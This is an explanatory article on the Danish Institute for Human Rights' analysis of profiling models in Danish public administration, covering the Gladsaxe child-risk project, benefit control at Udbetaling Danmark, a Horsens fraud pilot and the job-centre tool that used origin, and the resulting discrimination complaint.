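# The Danish Institute for Human Rights on algorithms and profiling in Danish public administration

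## The institute and the law it applies to profiling

The Danish Institute for Human Rights (Institut for Menneskerettigheder) is Denmark's national human rights institution, an independent public body that monitors how the state treats people's rights. Among other things, it studies how Danish authorities use statistical models to identify children who may be at risk, people who may be receiving benefits they are not entitled to, and newly unemployed people who may stay out of work for a long time. The institute calls these programs profiling models. They use data about a citizen to assess whether that person has a given characteristic, such as a high risk of long-term unemployment. The institute brought a discrimination complaint over one of these models, a tool for job centres, in 2020 and published its main analysis of profiling models in 2021.

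### What the institute can and cannot do

The institute became a separate body on 1 January 2013, after ten years in a joint institution with the Danish Institute for International Studies, according to its page *Acts and bylaws*. Its governing act, *Lov om Institut for Menneskerettigheder* (2012) in the state's law database Retsinformation, requires it to follow the Paris Principles, the United Nations' standards for national human rights institutions. The state pays it an annual grant, but no minister appoints board members. Under the 2012 text, a council of civil-society organisations picks six of the thirteen members, the universities six, and the staff elect one.

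The institute has two roles under the act. As a human rights institution, it monitors the situation in Denmark, does research, and advises parliament, ministries and other authorities. As an equality body for gender, race and ethnic origin, it helps victims of discrimination with their complaints, carries out its own investigations and publishes recommendations. Some of its advice is given in consultation responses, which are written comments on draft laws. In May 2024, a ministry asked for its view of a draft law on gender-equality reporting, and the institute answered a month later with its *Høringssvar over lovudkast om afskaffelse af ligestillingsredegørelser* (2024). Draft laws on AI go through the same procedure. On 14 September 2026, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the Danish digitalisation agency, opened for comment a draft law on how public authorities may develop and use AI systems that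 process personal data.

The act does not allow the institute to stop a model, fine an authority or overturn a decision. Authorities are free to ignore the institute's recommendations.

The institute can, however, seek a ruling on discrimination from the Equal Treatment Board (Ligebehandlingsnævnet), an administrative board chaired by a judge. Under *Bekendtgørelse af lov om Ligebehandlingsnævnet*, the Board's act as consolidated in November 2024, the institute may bring cases of principle or of general public interest, while anyone else needs a legal interest of their own. The minister who proposed this arrangement to Folketinget, the Danish parliament, in the 2015–16 session explained that belonging to a group that may have suffered discrimination would not be enough for a personal complaint. The Danish bar's council objected, concerned about legal certainty if only the institute could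 bring cases of principle. Beskæftigelsesministeriet, the employment ministry, replied that the Board needed to be able to hear some cases without an identifiable victim, and that individuals with a legal interest could still raise questions of principle.

Profiling models fit the ministry's description fairly well. A model scores a whole population in the same way, and a person with a bad score can hardly find out whether someone of another ethnic origin, with otherwise identical data, would have received a better one.

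When the institute brings a case, the Board can decide that unlawful discrimination has taken place. If the authority does not comply, the Board must take the matter to court if the institute asks. But the Board hears only discrimination cases, and most of the institute's objections to profiling models concern other law. The institute's mandate may change. Member states had to transpose Directive 2024/1499, one of two new EU directives on standards for equality bodies, into national law by 19 June 2026. The government told Folketinget in a note that it expected the proposals to require amendments to the institute's act, and NJORD Law Firm lists an implementing bill among the government's plans.

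### The 2021 report

The main analysis is *Når algoritmer sagsbehandler* (Akhtar, Thomsen and colleagues, 2021), which exists only in Danish. The institute's English page translates the title as *When algorithms process cases*. Marya Akhtar worked on every chapter, Frej Klem Thomsen co-wrote those on technology, transparency and discrimination, and Rikke Frank Jørgensen and Pernille Boye Koch contributed to several others. The analysis started from the premise that Danish politicians had mostly discussed the gains from AI and ethical principles for it, and only occasionally citizens' rights.

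The report has three parts. The first sets out the law and the technology. The second covers what an authority should have in place before and while it uses a model, including for the decision to build it, the data that go into it and the use of its results. The third covers transparency and discrimination, which the report treats as special problems.

Akhtar and colleagues cover a narrower subject than the public debate about AI. They deal only with machine-learning models that authorities use in and around decisions about individual citizens. This includes the stage before a case exists, when an authority uses a model to help choose whom to look at. They leave out sector-specific legislation and, with some regret, the authorities' dependence on private suppliers.

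The institute's evidence consists of four cases: a model for finding vulnerable children in the municipality of Gladsaxe, benefit control at the payments agency Udbetaling Danmark, a fraud-control model in the municipality of Horsens, and the national profiling tool for unemployed people. The institute compiled them from access requests, interviews in 2019, press coverage and public material. These sources show how authorities designed and described their models better than they show how well the models worked. The Udbetaling Danmark case also falls partly outside the study's scope, because most of the agency's models were simple search patterns that staff had configured by hand.

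### Three bodies of law

Most of the legal analysis concerns administrative law, which is not an obvious subject for a human rights institute, and Akhtar and colleagues give several reasons for the choice. Human rights law has few concrete written rules on how an authority must handle a case, but the European Court of Human Rights examines whether the national process involved the citizen adequately and gave them a reasonable chance to protect their interests. The European Convention on Human Rights also requires a proper legal ground for any interference with the relevant rights, much as Danish law requires an authority to have a legal basis for what it does. Both bodies of law also serve what Danes call *retssikkerhed*, or legal certainty, which means protection against unlawful, arbitrary or unforeseeable treatment by authorities that are far stronger than the individual.

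The argument shows that Danish administrative law and the human rights conventions overlap in purpose, but not that every breach of Danish procedure is also a breach of human rights. The overlap is probably enough for the institute, because administrative law has the detailed rules that the conventions lack, and those rules bind every Danish authority, whatever technology it uses.

Some of those rules govern the content of a decision. The authority must have a legal basis and may not act against statute. It may give weight only to considerations that the legislature has recognised as relevant, so age, for instance, may count under one provision but not under another. It must treat like cases alike and act proportionately. Where the legislature has left it discretion, the authority must exercise that discretion on the facts of each case and may not replace it with a fixed rule of its own.

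The procedural rules are at least as important for profiling. An authority must gather the information a case needs, let the citizen comment on it (the duty to hear the parties), give reasons for its decision and grant access to the file. For most of these rules, a breach can make the decision invalid. The Danish parliamentary ombudsman had already found that authorities overlook these rules when they digitise. Some had not heard the citizen when an IT system automatically fetched information from registers and earlier cases.

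Data protection law, the second body, comes mainly from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its basic principles are:

- lawful, fair and transparent processing
- purpose limitation, which ties data to the stated purpose of their collection
- data minimisation, under which an authority may use no more personal data than its purpose requires
- accuracy
- limits on storage
- integrity and confidentiality
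- accountability, meaning that the authority must be able to show that it follows the other principles

Data protection principles apply to a profiling model both when developers train it on personal data and when it processes a particular citizen's data, for example through register linking, which combines data from separate public registers. Data minimisation is difficult to reconcile with machine learning, which usually needs many pieces of information about each of many people, because nobody knows for certain at the outset which pieces will be useful.

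Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Even then, stricter conditions apply to sensitive data.

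For a public authority, the exception that matters is authorisation by law, but Akhtar and colleagues found that the law is unsettled on what this requires. One reading requires a statute that expressly permits the automation, while the other requires only a statute that permits the decision, however it is made. Under the second reading, Article 22 would add little, because a Danish authority already needs a legal basis for its decisions.

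The third body of law is the prohibition of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person worse than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. A model can raise the question of direct discrimination if its data include ethnic origin, or of indirect discrimination if other information has the same effect. Akhtar and colleagues rely mainly on EU law because its directives and court rulings illustrate the problems best, but they concede that it covers only some of the fields in which Danish authorities decide cases. A shorter note from the institute in October 2021, *Når algoritmer sagsbehandler: Risiko for diskrimination i det offentliges brug af profileringsmodeller*, starts from the state's broader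 duty under human rights law to ensure that nobody suffers discrimination, whether or not AI is used.

### Decision support and full automation

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so whether it applies depends largely on how the authority uses a model's result. In a fully automated decision, the result leads directly to the outcome, as when a system approves or rejects grant applications by itself. In decision support, the result is one input to a caseworker's decision. Akhtar and colleagues count three uses as support: selecting people for a possible case, ranking existing cases, and adding information to a case. Most of the Danish models they knew of were used for decision support, so Article 22 did not apply to them. The rest of the GDPR did, including the duty to assess the risks before high-risk processing begins.

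The institute sees a considerable grey zone between decision support and automated decisions. A caseworker might handle 200 cases a month, see the model's result at the start of each, and depart from it twice. This is formally decision support because a person signed every decision, but the model's result may have determined 198 of them. The grey zone also includes automatic processes in which a caseworker can approve or overrule the result before it becomes final.

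The two departures do not prove much by themselves. The model might be very good, or the caseworker might have studied all 200 files and honestly agreed with it 198 times. One would have to know what else the caseworker reads, how much time there is for each case, and what happens to someone who often disagrees with the model. Akhtar and colleagues therefore ask how the authority secures human control. That makes the line hard to check from outside, and an authority can easily avoid Article 22, at least formally, by putting a person at the end of the process.

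Administrative law applies whether a decision is fully automated or made by a caseworker with a model's help. Danish law distinguishes rules with unambiguous criteria, such as "more than 250 calendar days a year", from rules that call for judgement, such as "most of the year". The ombudsman holds that, as a starting point, an authority can automate only what it can decide by objective criteria fixed in advance. If a question has no clear yes or no answer, a person must decide it. The law forbids replacing individual judgement with a standard rule, and a caseworker who has discretion but follows the model every time comes close to doing that.

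### How a model sorts people

Machine learning begins with training data, typically information about people whose cases the authority has already decided. A learning algorithm searches these data for combinations of variables (age, employment, address and so on) that go together with the property the authority wants to predict. The resulting model therefore learns from the authority's earlier practice, and if that practice was biased against some group, the model can reproduce the bias. The model may also learn to predict something slightly different from what the authority must assess under the law. For example, past cases in which a municipality removed a child from home are not the same as cases in which a child was doing badly.

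A decision tree, one common type of model, applies a series of tests to a person's data. Each test sends the person down one of two branches, until they reach an end point with others who had similar results. The estimated probability that a new person has the property is the share of people in the training data at the same end point who had it. Somebody must then choose a threshold, the probability above which the model flags a person.

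A model can wrongly flag a person (a false positive) or wrongly fail to flag one (a false negative). An invented example shows how the threshold connects these two errors. Suppose a tree sorts 1,000 families, 100 of which have the property, into three end points. The first holds 50 families, of which 30 (60 per cent) have the property. The second holds 150, of which 45 (30 per cent) have it. The third holds the other 800, of which 25 (about 3 per cent) have it.

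| Threshold | Families flagged | False positives | False negatives | Share of all families misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 50 | 20 | 70 | 9 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 200 | 125 | 25 | 15 per cent |

Lowering the threshold includes the second end point. The model then correctly flags 45 more families, but it also wrongly flags 105 others because it cannot distinguish between the two groups. Raising the threshold again avoids the 105 wrong flags but misses the 45 families. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the developers would need better data or a better model.

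The overall error rate is a poor guide to choosing the threshold. In this example, a model that flagged nobody would misjudge only 10 per cent of families, but it would be useless. The consequences of a flag matter more. False positives harm the people wrongly flagged if a flag starts an investigation or a sanction, whereas if it can lead to a grant, false negatives mean that people are refused money they have a right to. Akhtar and colleagues therefore treat the threshold as a design choice with consequences for legal certainty, even though a developer may set it on purely technical grounds.

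## Gladsaxe's model for vulnerable children and the control of benefits

The municipality of Gladsaxe, just outside Copenhagen, never got as far as choosing a threshold for its model. It began the work in mid-2017 because its staff were finding vulnerable children late. Akhtar and colleagues report that staff identified only just over a quarter of these children before school age, and just over a third after the child had turned 12. Staff who reviewed old cases saw that several departments had each noticed signs of trouble earlier but nobody had put the signs together, according to Kristensen's *Hvorfor Gladsaxemodellen fejlede* (2022). Kristensen, a doctoral student at the University of Southern Denmark, studied the project through the municipality's documents and 13 interviews with its politicians, directors and staff.

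### The plan in Gladsaxe

The developers picked 44 variables as possible signs of risk, drawing on research literature, ten old cases and the judgement of the municipality's professionals. The variables included the parents' employment history, citizenship and address, the child's language, childcare and use of dental care, and earlier reports of concern about the child. The data would come from nine registers, including the national civil register, dental records and the municipality's employment system.

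A learning algorithm would build a decision tree from these data. Gladsaxe preferred a decision tree because people could follow its intermediate steps. The tree would assess every family with children in the municipality at regular intervals and alert a caseworker whenever the estimated probability of a child doing badly passed the threshold. The caseworker would first decide whether there was reason to go on and, if so, contact the family and ask for consent to examine the case in detail. The municipality would consider offering help only after that. A family whose child had only a raised risk could decline the offer without consequences. If a family refused consent, the caseworker would delete the case.

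That left people a good deal of control over what happened after the model flagged a family. But the municipality would have asked the family for consent only after linking the family's data, running the model on it and having a caseworker look at the result. It would not have asked families that the model did not flag.

### The refusal and the national plan

Gladsaxe still needed a legal basis for linking the registers. The government had made it a "free municipality", which allowed it to apply for exemptions from national law, and in September 2017 the council voted 24 to 1 to apply. The ministry for economic affairs and the interior rejected the application in December because the government wanted to give every municipality the same power through general legislation, as part of a strategy against "parallel societies" known as the ghetto package.

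The government presented the package on 1 March 2018 and cited Gladsaxe's application as an inspiration. Two days later the newspaper *Politiken* reported that the government wanted to monitor all families with children and give them points. Critics compared the project to Orwell's *1984*, East Germany and China. Kristensen correctly objects that Gladsaxe never planned a points system, since its decision tree would have given percentages for groups of families. The difference probably mattered little to people who complained that the authorities would monitor every family to find a few.

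The national plan then stalled. Folketinget passed a new Data Protection Act in May 2018, but the act did not allow Gladsaxe's project to go ahead. A law on "holistic plans" raised hopes for it again in June, and Mai Mercado, the minister for children and social affairs, supported the project in Folketinget that month. On 3 December thieves took four computers from Gladsaxe's town hall, one of which held a spreadsheet with about 20,000 civil registration numbers. The theft was not directly connected to the model, but the press linked the two. On 14 December Christina Egelund of Liberal Alliance, one of the governing parties, withdrew the party's support, and the project lost its backing in Folketinget.

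### Two explanations of the end

According to Akhtar and colleagues, Gladsaxe ended the project in late 2018 for a technical reason. Tests showed that the error rate would be too high, mainly because the municipality had only 117 known cases of vulnerable children aged 0 to 6 for the algorithm to learn from. These tests must have been preliminary, because the developers had not yet decided on the decision tree's rules for splitting and stopping or validated a finished model.

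Kristensen dates the decision to a steering group meeting in January 2019 and attributes it to intense criticism in the press, fading political support and concern for citizens' trust. The councillors had approved the project without quite understanding it, and several felt unable to defend it when the criticism came. Kristensen mentions problems with data access and quality, but still concludes that the municipality had the capacity to complete the project, which is hard to reconcile with 117 cases. The interviews took place in 2020, mostly concerned leadership, and were with people who had lived through the criticism, so they may give politics more weight than it had in the developers' work. Equally, the municipality might have been more comfortable giving a human rights institute a technical reason in 2019.

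Both explanations are probably true. The model was not ready because of its error rate, and Gladsaxe had considered two remedies for its shortage of cases: training the model on older children and on cases from other municipalities, or adding variables that it expected to be strong predictors, above all health data from its health visitors and data from its substance-abuse centre. Either remedy meant using more personal data just when the municipality was losing its political backing and its citizens' trust, which is probably why nobody tried to repair the model.

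### Benefit control at Udbetaling Danmark

Udbetaling Danmark had the statutory authority that Gladsaxe lacked. The agency pays benefits including state pensions, housing support, parental leave benefits and child benefits, and its Joint Data Unit looks for payments that people should not have received. It gained a legal basis for linking registers in May 2015 and then began to build models. By 2019 it was running about 60 models.

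Each model looked for a type of error that the agency or the municipalities had seen before, such as a single parent who in fact lived with a partner, or a parent on leave from a job that never existed. Most of the models were search patterns that staff had written after studying old cases. The newer models used machine learning. Some were naive Bayes models, which calculate how each variable on its own changes the probability of a wrong payment and then combine the results. Others used cluster analysis, which finds patterns in the data without a predefined property to search for.

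A model typically ran once a week and produced an *undringsliste*, roughly a list of cases to wonder about. At first the list showed only case numbers and a general description of the variables involved. Caseworkers in the municipalities or at Udbetaling Danmark could then open a case, which gave them the full file and required them to notify the citizen. They assessed the case by hand and either closed it and notified the citizen again, or continued with it, usually by asking for more information.

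The agency first used data from its own benefit systems and the registers of persons, buildings and companies. It later added other sources, including income, tax and VAT data and what Akhtar and colleagues list as regional data on health. The models also increasingly used data about people in the citizen's network. For example, working for a company whose owner lived abroad could count as a sign of risk, although the employee has no say in where the owner lives.

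Udbetaling Danmark argued that the models made casework more uniform, let staff concentrate on high-risk cases, found wrong payments earlier and spared citizens unfounded inquiries. KL, the association of Danish municipalities, provides some evidence on the last claim in *Effektmåling af kommunernes kontrolindsats 2024*, which counts control cases by where they came from. The averages below divide KL's totals for repayment claims and future savings by the number of cases with an effect.

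| Source of the case | Cases in 2024 | Cases with an effect | Hit rate | Average value of a case with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Data Unit | 7,154 | 1,243 | 17 per cent | about 52,000 kroner |
| The municipality itself | 9,911 | 3,660 | 37 per cent | about 84,000 kroner |
| Anonymous tips | 1,769 | 267 | 15 per cent | about 94,000 kroner |

The unit's cases led to a result only slightly more often than anonymous tips did, and less than half as often as cases the municipalities began themselves. The comparison with municipal cases is not quite fair, because municipal staff tend to open a case when they already know something, whereas the models are supposed to find people nobody suspected. A random sample of benefit recipients would be a better comparison. Still, about five in six of the unit's cases ended without a result, which is a high share for a system meant to reduce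 unfounded inquiries.

### Amnesty's criticism and the agency's reply

Amnesty International examined the system in *Coded Injustice* (2024). It objected to the scale of the register linking, which covers millions of residents, including people who merely share a household with a benefit recipient. It also objected that many of the models search for "unusual" living arrangements, a term that no law clearly defines, and argued that such models risk targeting migrants, people with disabilities and others whose households differ from the majority's.

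Its most specific finding concerned "Model Abroad", which is meant to help find people who take benefits out of the country without permission. The model scores the strength of a person's ties to each foreign country, using factors including citizenship, stays abroad and property abroad. It rates that strength relative to other recipients rather than against a fixed standard. The agency then gives priority to people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty called this direct discrimination. But it had only partial, redacted documents, and the agency refused every request for data that researchers could have used to test the models for bias. Amnesty therefore showed how a model could disadvantage a group but could not measure how often it did.

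Amnesty International UK's press release *Denmark* also suggested that the system amounts to social scoring, which the EU's AI Act bans.

The agency's board replied to the employment minister on 28 November 2024 that much of Amnesty's criticism was based on factual errors (Udbetaling Danmark, 2024). It wrote that the Joint Data Unit uses ordinary personal data from nine registers and the agency's own systems, and does not use sensitive data such as ethnicity or religion because it has no legal basis for doing so. The board rejected the charge of social scoring, arguing that the agency's controls have a defined purpose and are proportionate. It confirmed that the agency uses machine learning, but said that the agency fully understands the models and that employees investigate every case by hand.

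Some of these answers cover less than they seem to. The agency confirmed that it uses citizenship and pointed out that citizenship is not sensitive data. This answers a data protection objection but not a discrimination one, since a model can still disadvantage people because of their nationality. The agency also denied profiling people to predict their future behaviour, but a model that estimates whether someone is wrongly receiving a benefit today is still a profiling model in the institute's sense. The institute also listed regional health data. The agency wrote that it uses citizens' contacts with municipalities and regions as information about where people are, which may be the same source, since the regions run the hospitals. Whether such a contact is sensitive would depend on what it reveals about the person's health.

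The board illustrated proportionality with its check for pensioners who take their pension abroad without the right to do so. The model automatically excludes 98 per cent of pensioners, leaving 2 per cent whom staff may check. In 2023 staff opened 351 cases and made 36 decisions, about one for every ten cases. The decisions were worth 9.2 million kroner in total, or roughly 256,000 kroner each.

The system is still running. In 2025 municipalities handled 20,123 control cases, a third of them from the Joint Data Unit, according to KL's *Effektmåling af kommunernes kontrolindsats 2025*. The system's remit may grow, since the government proposed moving student grants to Udbetaling Danmark in June 2026, in Forsknings-, Uddannelses- og Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af SU-loven og forskellige andre love* (2026). Christina Egelund, the minister behind the bill, had withdrawn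 Liberal Alliance's support for the Gladsaxe project in 2018.

The draft law on AI that went out for comment in September 2026 would give all public authorities a general legal basis for developing and using AI on personal data. Gladsaxe had no such legal basis in 2017, although permission to use AI does not necessarily include permission to link nine registers. Critics say the draft's requirements for human control are unclear. David Ulrik Kristiansen, founder of Mimer Cybersecurity, criticised the draft in Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026). The following month, Marie Pallesgaard Vithen, deputy chair of the social workers' union, warned about AI in municipal casework in Computerworld's *AI buldrer ind i den kommunale sagsbehandling* (2026).

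### Horsens and the shortage of fraud cases

Even with data from the whole country, Udbetaling Danmark sometimes had too few confirmed wrong payments of a given type to build a model with a low error rate. The municipality of Horsens had the same problem on a much smaller scale. In early 2019 it began a pilot project with two master's students from Aarhus University. Their model would assess only control cases that a caseworker had already decided to pursue, rather than search the population for suspects. It would mark each case as having a high or low probability of fraud, so that staff could decide how much time to spend on it. Horsens believed that it needed no separate legal basis because the data were already part of the case.

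The students had about 1,200 old cases with roughly 35 variables each, including income, benefits, address history, number of cohabitants, gender and age. Only 75 of the cases had ended in a finding of fraud. A model that never flagged anybody would therefore be right in 93.75 per cent of cases, and a learning algorithm trained to minimise errors will tend towards that useless result.

Horsens considered false negatives the worse error. Caseworkers would examine every high-risk case thoroughly and could identify false positives, but they would spend less time on low-risk cases and might miss a fraud there. (The appendix to the institute's report uses the term "false positive" here, but it describes fraud cases marked as low risk, which are false negatives.) The developers therefore built a training set with equal numbers of fraud and non-fraud cases. A model that flags nobody is wrong half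 the time on such a set, so the algorithm has to learn what distinguishes the two groups.

Rebalancing has a drawback, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a model catches 80 per cent of fraud cases and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others. In a balanced set of 75 and 75, it flags 60 fraud cases and 15 others, so 80 per cent of its flags are correct. Among the real 1,200 cases, it flags the same 60 fraud cases but 225 others, so only 21 per cent of its flags are correct. It also misclassifies 240 cases in all, against 75 for the model that flags nobody. Even a fairly good model is therefore likely to have a low hit rate, like the Joint Data Unit's, where fraud is rare.

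Horsens trained nine models and compared their error rates, their precision (the share of flagged cases that are fraud) and their recall (the share of fraud cases that the model flags). It fully developed two of them. One was a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between fraud cases and other cases but is hard for people to interpret. The other was a logistic regression, which made more errors but has a weight for each variable that anyone can read in the code. Horsens used neither because it judged the dataset too small and the error rate too high. It considered pooling cases with other municipalities but did not start.

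### When more data is too much

Gladsaxe and Horsens could have given their models more data by adding people or by adding variables about each person. Adding people makes it easier to tell real patterns from chance ones. Adding variables allows finer distinctions, but, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, only if the number of variables is in reasonable proportion to the number of people. Otherwise the algorithm picks up coincidences. Gladsaxe had fewer than three known cases for each of its 44 variables, and Horsens had about two fraud cases for each of its 35. With so few cases, more variables might well have made the models worse at judging new people, and leaving them out would then have served both data minimisation and accuracy.

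The conflict is real when an extra variable is a strong predictor, as Gladsaxe expected its health and substance-abuse data to be. Data minimisation applies to each piece of information as well as to the total amount, so an authority may not use even one useful piece if doing so would be a disproportionate intrusion.

By that test, using the substance-abuse data looks hard to justify. The municipality would run the data through the model at regular intervals, mostly to conclude that nothing was wrong. It also had a less intrusive alternative, because staff who treat a parent can themselves report concerns about a child. One councillor told Kristensen that families might turn the health visitor away if they feared being put in a category, in which case the children would lose the visits and the municipality would lose the data. Training the model on pseudonymised cases from other municipalities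 seems easier to justify, even though it involves more people, because it need not add to the data the model uses about each family.

Gladsaxe's former chief executive responded that not using the data is also an ethical choice when a child is suffering unnoticed. That argument has force if the model finds children whom no professional is worried about, but Gladsaxe stopped the project before anyone could find out whether it did.

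A decision from 2019 suggests how strict the rule can be. The telecoms company TDC had to store location data for picture messages, but its system could do so only by storing location data for all mobile data traffic. The Data Protection Agency, which supervises data protection in Denmark, expressed serious criticism and did not accept the system's design or the cost of a new one as an excuse. Akhtar and colleagues consider the case instructive for public authorities too. The analogy is limited because TDC admitted that it had no use for the extra data, whereas a municipality would insist that every variable had a purpose.

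It might not know whether that was true until it had trained the model, and by then it would already have processed the data. It can reduce the harm by training on pseudonymised data and then dropping the variables that contribute little before it runs the model on the population. Horsens did part of this when it replaced addresses with postcodes and exact incomes with broad bands. Such protection is imperfect, as an analysis of the 1990 US census found that place of residence, gender and date of birth were enough to single out 53 per cent of the population. Horsens kept postcode, gender and age, along with marital and address history.

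Udbetaling Danmark defends its screening of pensioners by saying it can filter out the 98 per cent only by processing their data. This is true of any screening, so it doesn't show that any particular register is necessary. The agency could test whether one is by removing one source at a time, or the data on people in the citizen's network, and counting how many wrong payments the models then miss.

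Using less data can also make unequal treatment harder to detect. The Joint Data Unit holds no information on ethnicity, so it cannot check directly whether its models flag ethnic minorities more often than others.

More data also doesn't help if the data are misleading. Udbetaling Danmark updates its models with the results of cases that caseworkers have investigated, so it learns much more about the people it flagged than about those it did not. If a model overlooks some kind of error, the next version may overlook it too. Akhtar and colleagues suggest choosing some cases at random, which they find relatively unproblematic when a tax authority selects returns for a manual check. Investigating randomly chosen families to see whether their children are doing badly would be much harder to defend, so a municipality like Gladsaxe would have had few ways to learn which children its model had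 missed.

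## Profiling newly unemployed people at job centres

The Danish Agency for Labour Market and Recruitment (STAR) built a national tool to predict which newly unemployed people would stay out of work for a long time. It trained the version for people on unemployment benefit with data from about 112,000 spells of unemployment between 2014 and 2016, far more cases than Gladsaxe or Horsens had. One of the variables was origin (*herkomst*), the statistical category that sorts people as Danish, immigrant or descendant, and as Western or non-Western. The institute considered the use of this variable direct discrimination and complained to the Equal Treatment Board.

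### How the tool worked

The tool came out of a 2014 reform of employment policy, and the political agreement behind the reform already listed origin as a possible criterion. People who registered as unemployed on the public job portal, Jobnet, could answer ten questions about their education, their job search and how soon they expected to find work. Anyone who skipped the questionnaire got no profile. For the rest, STAR combined the answers with register data on age, origin, earnings and time on public benefits. A decision tree then placed each person inside or outside a risk group, and both the person and the caseworker could see the result.

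STAR counted people as long-term unemployed if they were out of work for at least 26 weeks without a break of seven weeks or more. It trained several decision trees and compared their errors. Akhtar and colleagues report that it also checked whether the tests in each tree made sense for the Danish labour market. The tree it chose identified nine groups, which together made up about 20 per cent of the people in the training data. Of the people in these groups, 67 per cent became long-term unemployed, compared with 39 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 people, about 200 would therefore be in the nine groups, and about 134 of them would become long-term unemployed, as would about 312 of the other 800.

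| | Became long-term unemployed | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 134 | 66 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 312 | 488 | 800 |
| Total | 446 | 554 | 1,000 |

The model identified 134 of the 446 people who became long-term unemployed, or about 30 per cent. It flagged about 200 people in total, and a third of them did not become long-term unemployed. This is better than chance, since 200 people chosen at random would have included about 89 who did. But a caseworker who relied on the flag would have overlooked most of the people the tool was meant to find. The model was also trained on these same people's data, and models usually perform somewhat worse on new people.

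STAR had a separate version of the tool for people under 30 on education benefit, with a limit of 52 weeks. It flagged about 10 per cent of them, of whom 62 per cent became long-term unemployed, compared with 25 per cent of the rest. Non-Western origin also helped to separate the groups in this version, but the institute's complaint concerned only the tool for people on unemployment benefit.

### Origin in the decision tree

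STAR received each person's country of birth, and their parents', from the civil register, but the model used only five categories: Danish, Western immigrant, non-Western immigrant, descendant of Western immigrants and descendant of non-Western immigrants. Kammeradvokaten, the state's legal adviser, describes this in *Notits om begrebet ”herkomst” i profilafklaringsværktøjet ift. databeskyttelsesforordningen* (2019) and adds that the tool would predict considerably less well without data on origin.

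The most important variable was how long a person expected to take to find a job. Everyone who expected to need more than six months went into the risk group, whatever their origin. For people who expected to find a job sooner, or did not know, the decision tree tested other variables, including origin and whether they were over 56.

The sources disagree about which origins the tool flagged. STAR's September 2019 guide classed all immigrants and the descendants of non-Western immigrants as high risk, and people of Danish origin and the descendants of Western immigrants as low risk. A January 2020 STAR note listed Western immigrants and the descendants of both Western and non-Western immigrants, but not non-Western immigrants themselves. Akhtar and colleagues mention only non-Western origin. STAR updated the tool in December 2019, which may explain part of the difference, but the note's omission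 of non-Western immigrants looks like a mistake.

By the institute's reading of the tree, the tool flagged 20.4 per cent of newly unemployed people, and 9.2 of those percentage points were people flagged because of their origin. Ligebehandlingsnævnet (2022), the Equal Treatment Board, recorded these figures and STAR's objection that the institute had drawn the tree incorrectly. According to STAR, the 9.2 per cent included both people who did not know when they would find work and people who expected to find it within six months.

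That objection corrects the description of the group, but origin was still part of the path that led to the flag. The institute's figure is probably an upper limit, because some of these people would have been flagged anyway, for instance because they were over 56. STAR also argued that origin never decided a result alone. This is true, since the person's answer mattered as well, but two people with the same answers, age and work history could still get different results because of origin. For example, an optimistic answer could keep a Danish person out of the risk group but not an immigrant.

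### Risks of discrimination and the difficulty of proof

Akhtar and colleagues identify bias inherited from training data as one of three types of discrimination risk in profiling models. This bias can arise when the data contain poorer records about a group, include too many or too few of its members, or reflect the authority's earlier practice. STAR's data can also reflect employers' decisions, which partly determine how long someone stays unemployed. If employers turned down applicants with foreign names, the algorithm would treat their resulting unemployment as a risk attached to the applicants. The training data also covered only people who had filled in the questionnaire, and according to STAR, about half of newly unemployed people chose not to use the tool.

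A model can also amplify a difference in its training data. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to recognise gender in photographs. Women made up 67 per cent of the people in kitchens in the training set, but the model classified 84 per cent of the people in kitchens as women. A decision tree can do something similar when it classifies everyone at an end point as at risk because their average risk is raised.

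The most complicated risk comes from design choices, because a developer can measure unequal treatment in several ways that often conflict. Akhtar and colleagues cite COMPAS, an American model for predicting reoffending. Its error rate was about 35 per cent for both black and white people. But among people the police did not arrest again within two years, it rated 45 per cent of black people as medium or high risk, against 23 per cent of white people. STAR monitored whether its tool became less precise for particular genders, age groups or origins. That was sensible, but even if the tool had been equally precise for every group, the objection that origin affected the result at all would have remained.

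Removing origin would have prevented its direct use but reduced accuracy somewhat. Another variable could still act as a proxy, or stand-in, for origin. STAR's training data included place of residence, which Akhtar and colleagues mention as a proxy for ethnicity.

Such indirect effects are hard to prove. Someone has to decide which groups to compare, find the proxies and check how the whole model treats people with and without them. EU law eases the burden of proof in some fields. The person must first show facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then prove that there was none. In an equal-pay case, the Court of Justice of the EU (the EU Court) required an employer with an opaque pay system to justify it, but only after the employee had shown that women earned less on average.

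A jobseeker who was a Danish citizen, born and raised in Denmark, found that Jobnet listed him as a descendant of a non-Western immigrant. He complained about his municipality's job centre in October 2019 and asked for 100,000 kroner in compensation. He also said that staff had marked the names of people of non-Danish ethnic origin on a list at an information meeting. The municipality replied that it kept no such lists, but that a consultant might have made one to see who needed an interpreter.

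In its decision of 21 October 2020, the Board of Equal Treatment (Ligebehandlingsnævnet, 2020) accepted that the job centre had used the information about the man's origin. But he lost the case, having not explained how this had led to worse treatment, although the Board had asked him to. The case was a weak test of the model because the job centre had noted that he had good job prospects and placed him in the ordinary programme for benefit recipients over 25. Even someone who had faced extra demands, though, would have had to find out what the caseworker would have demanded of a similar person of Danish origin.

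### The institute's complaint

The institute filed its complaint on 3 June 2020 under the Danish act against discrimination in the labour market, which also binds anyone who refers people to jobs. It did not need an individual victim, because it may bring cases of principle. Because a decision tree is easy to read, the institute could point to the test that used origin. *Klage til Ligebehandlingsnævnet* (2020) sets out the institute's argument, and STAR's replies appear in the Board's decision.

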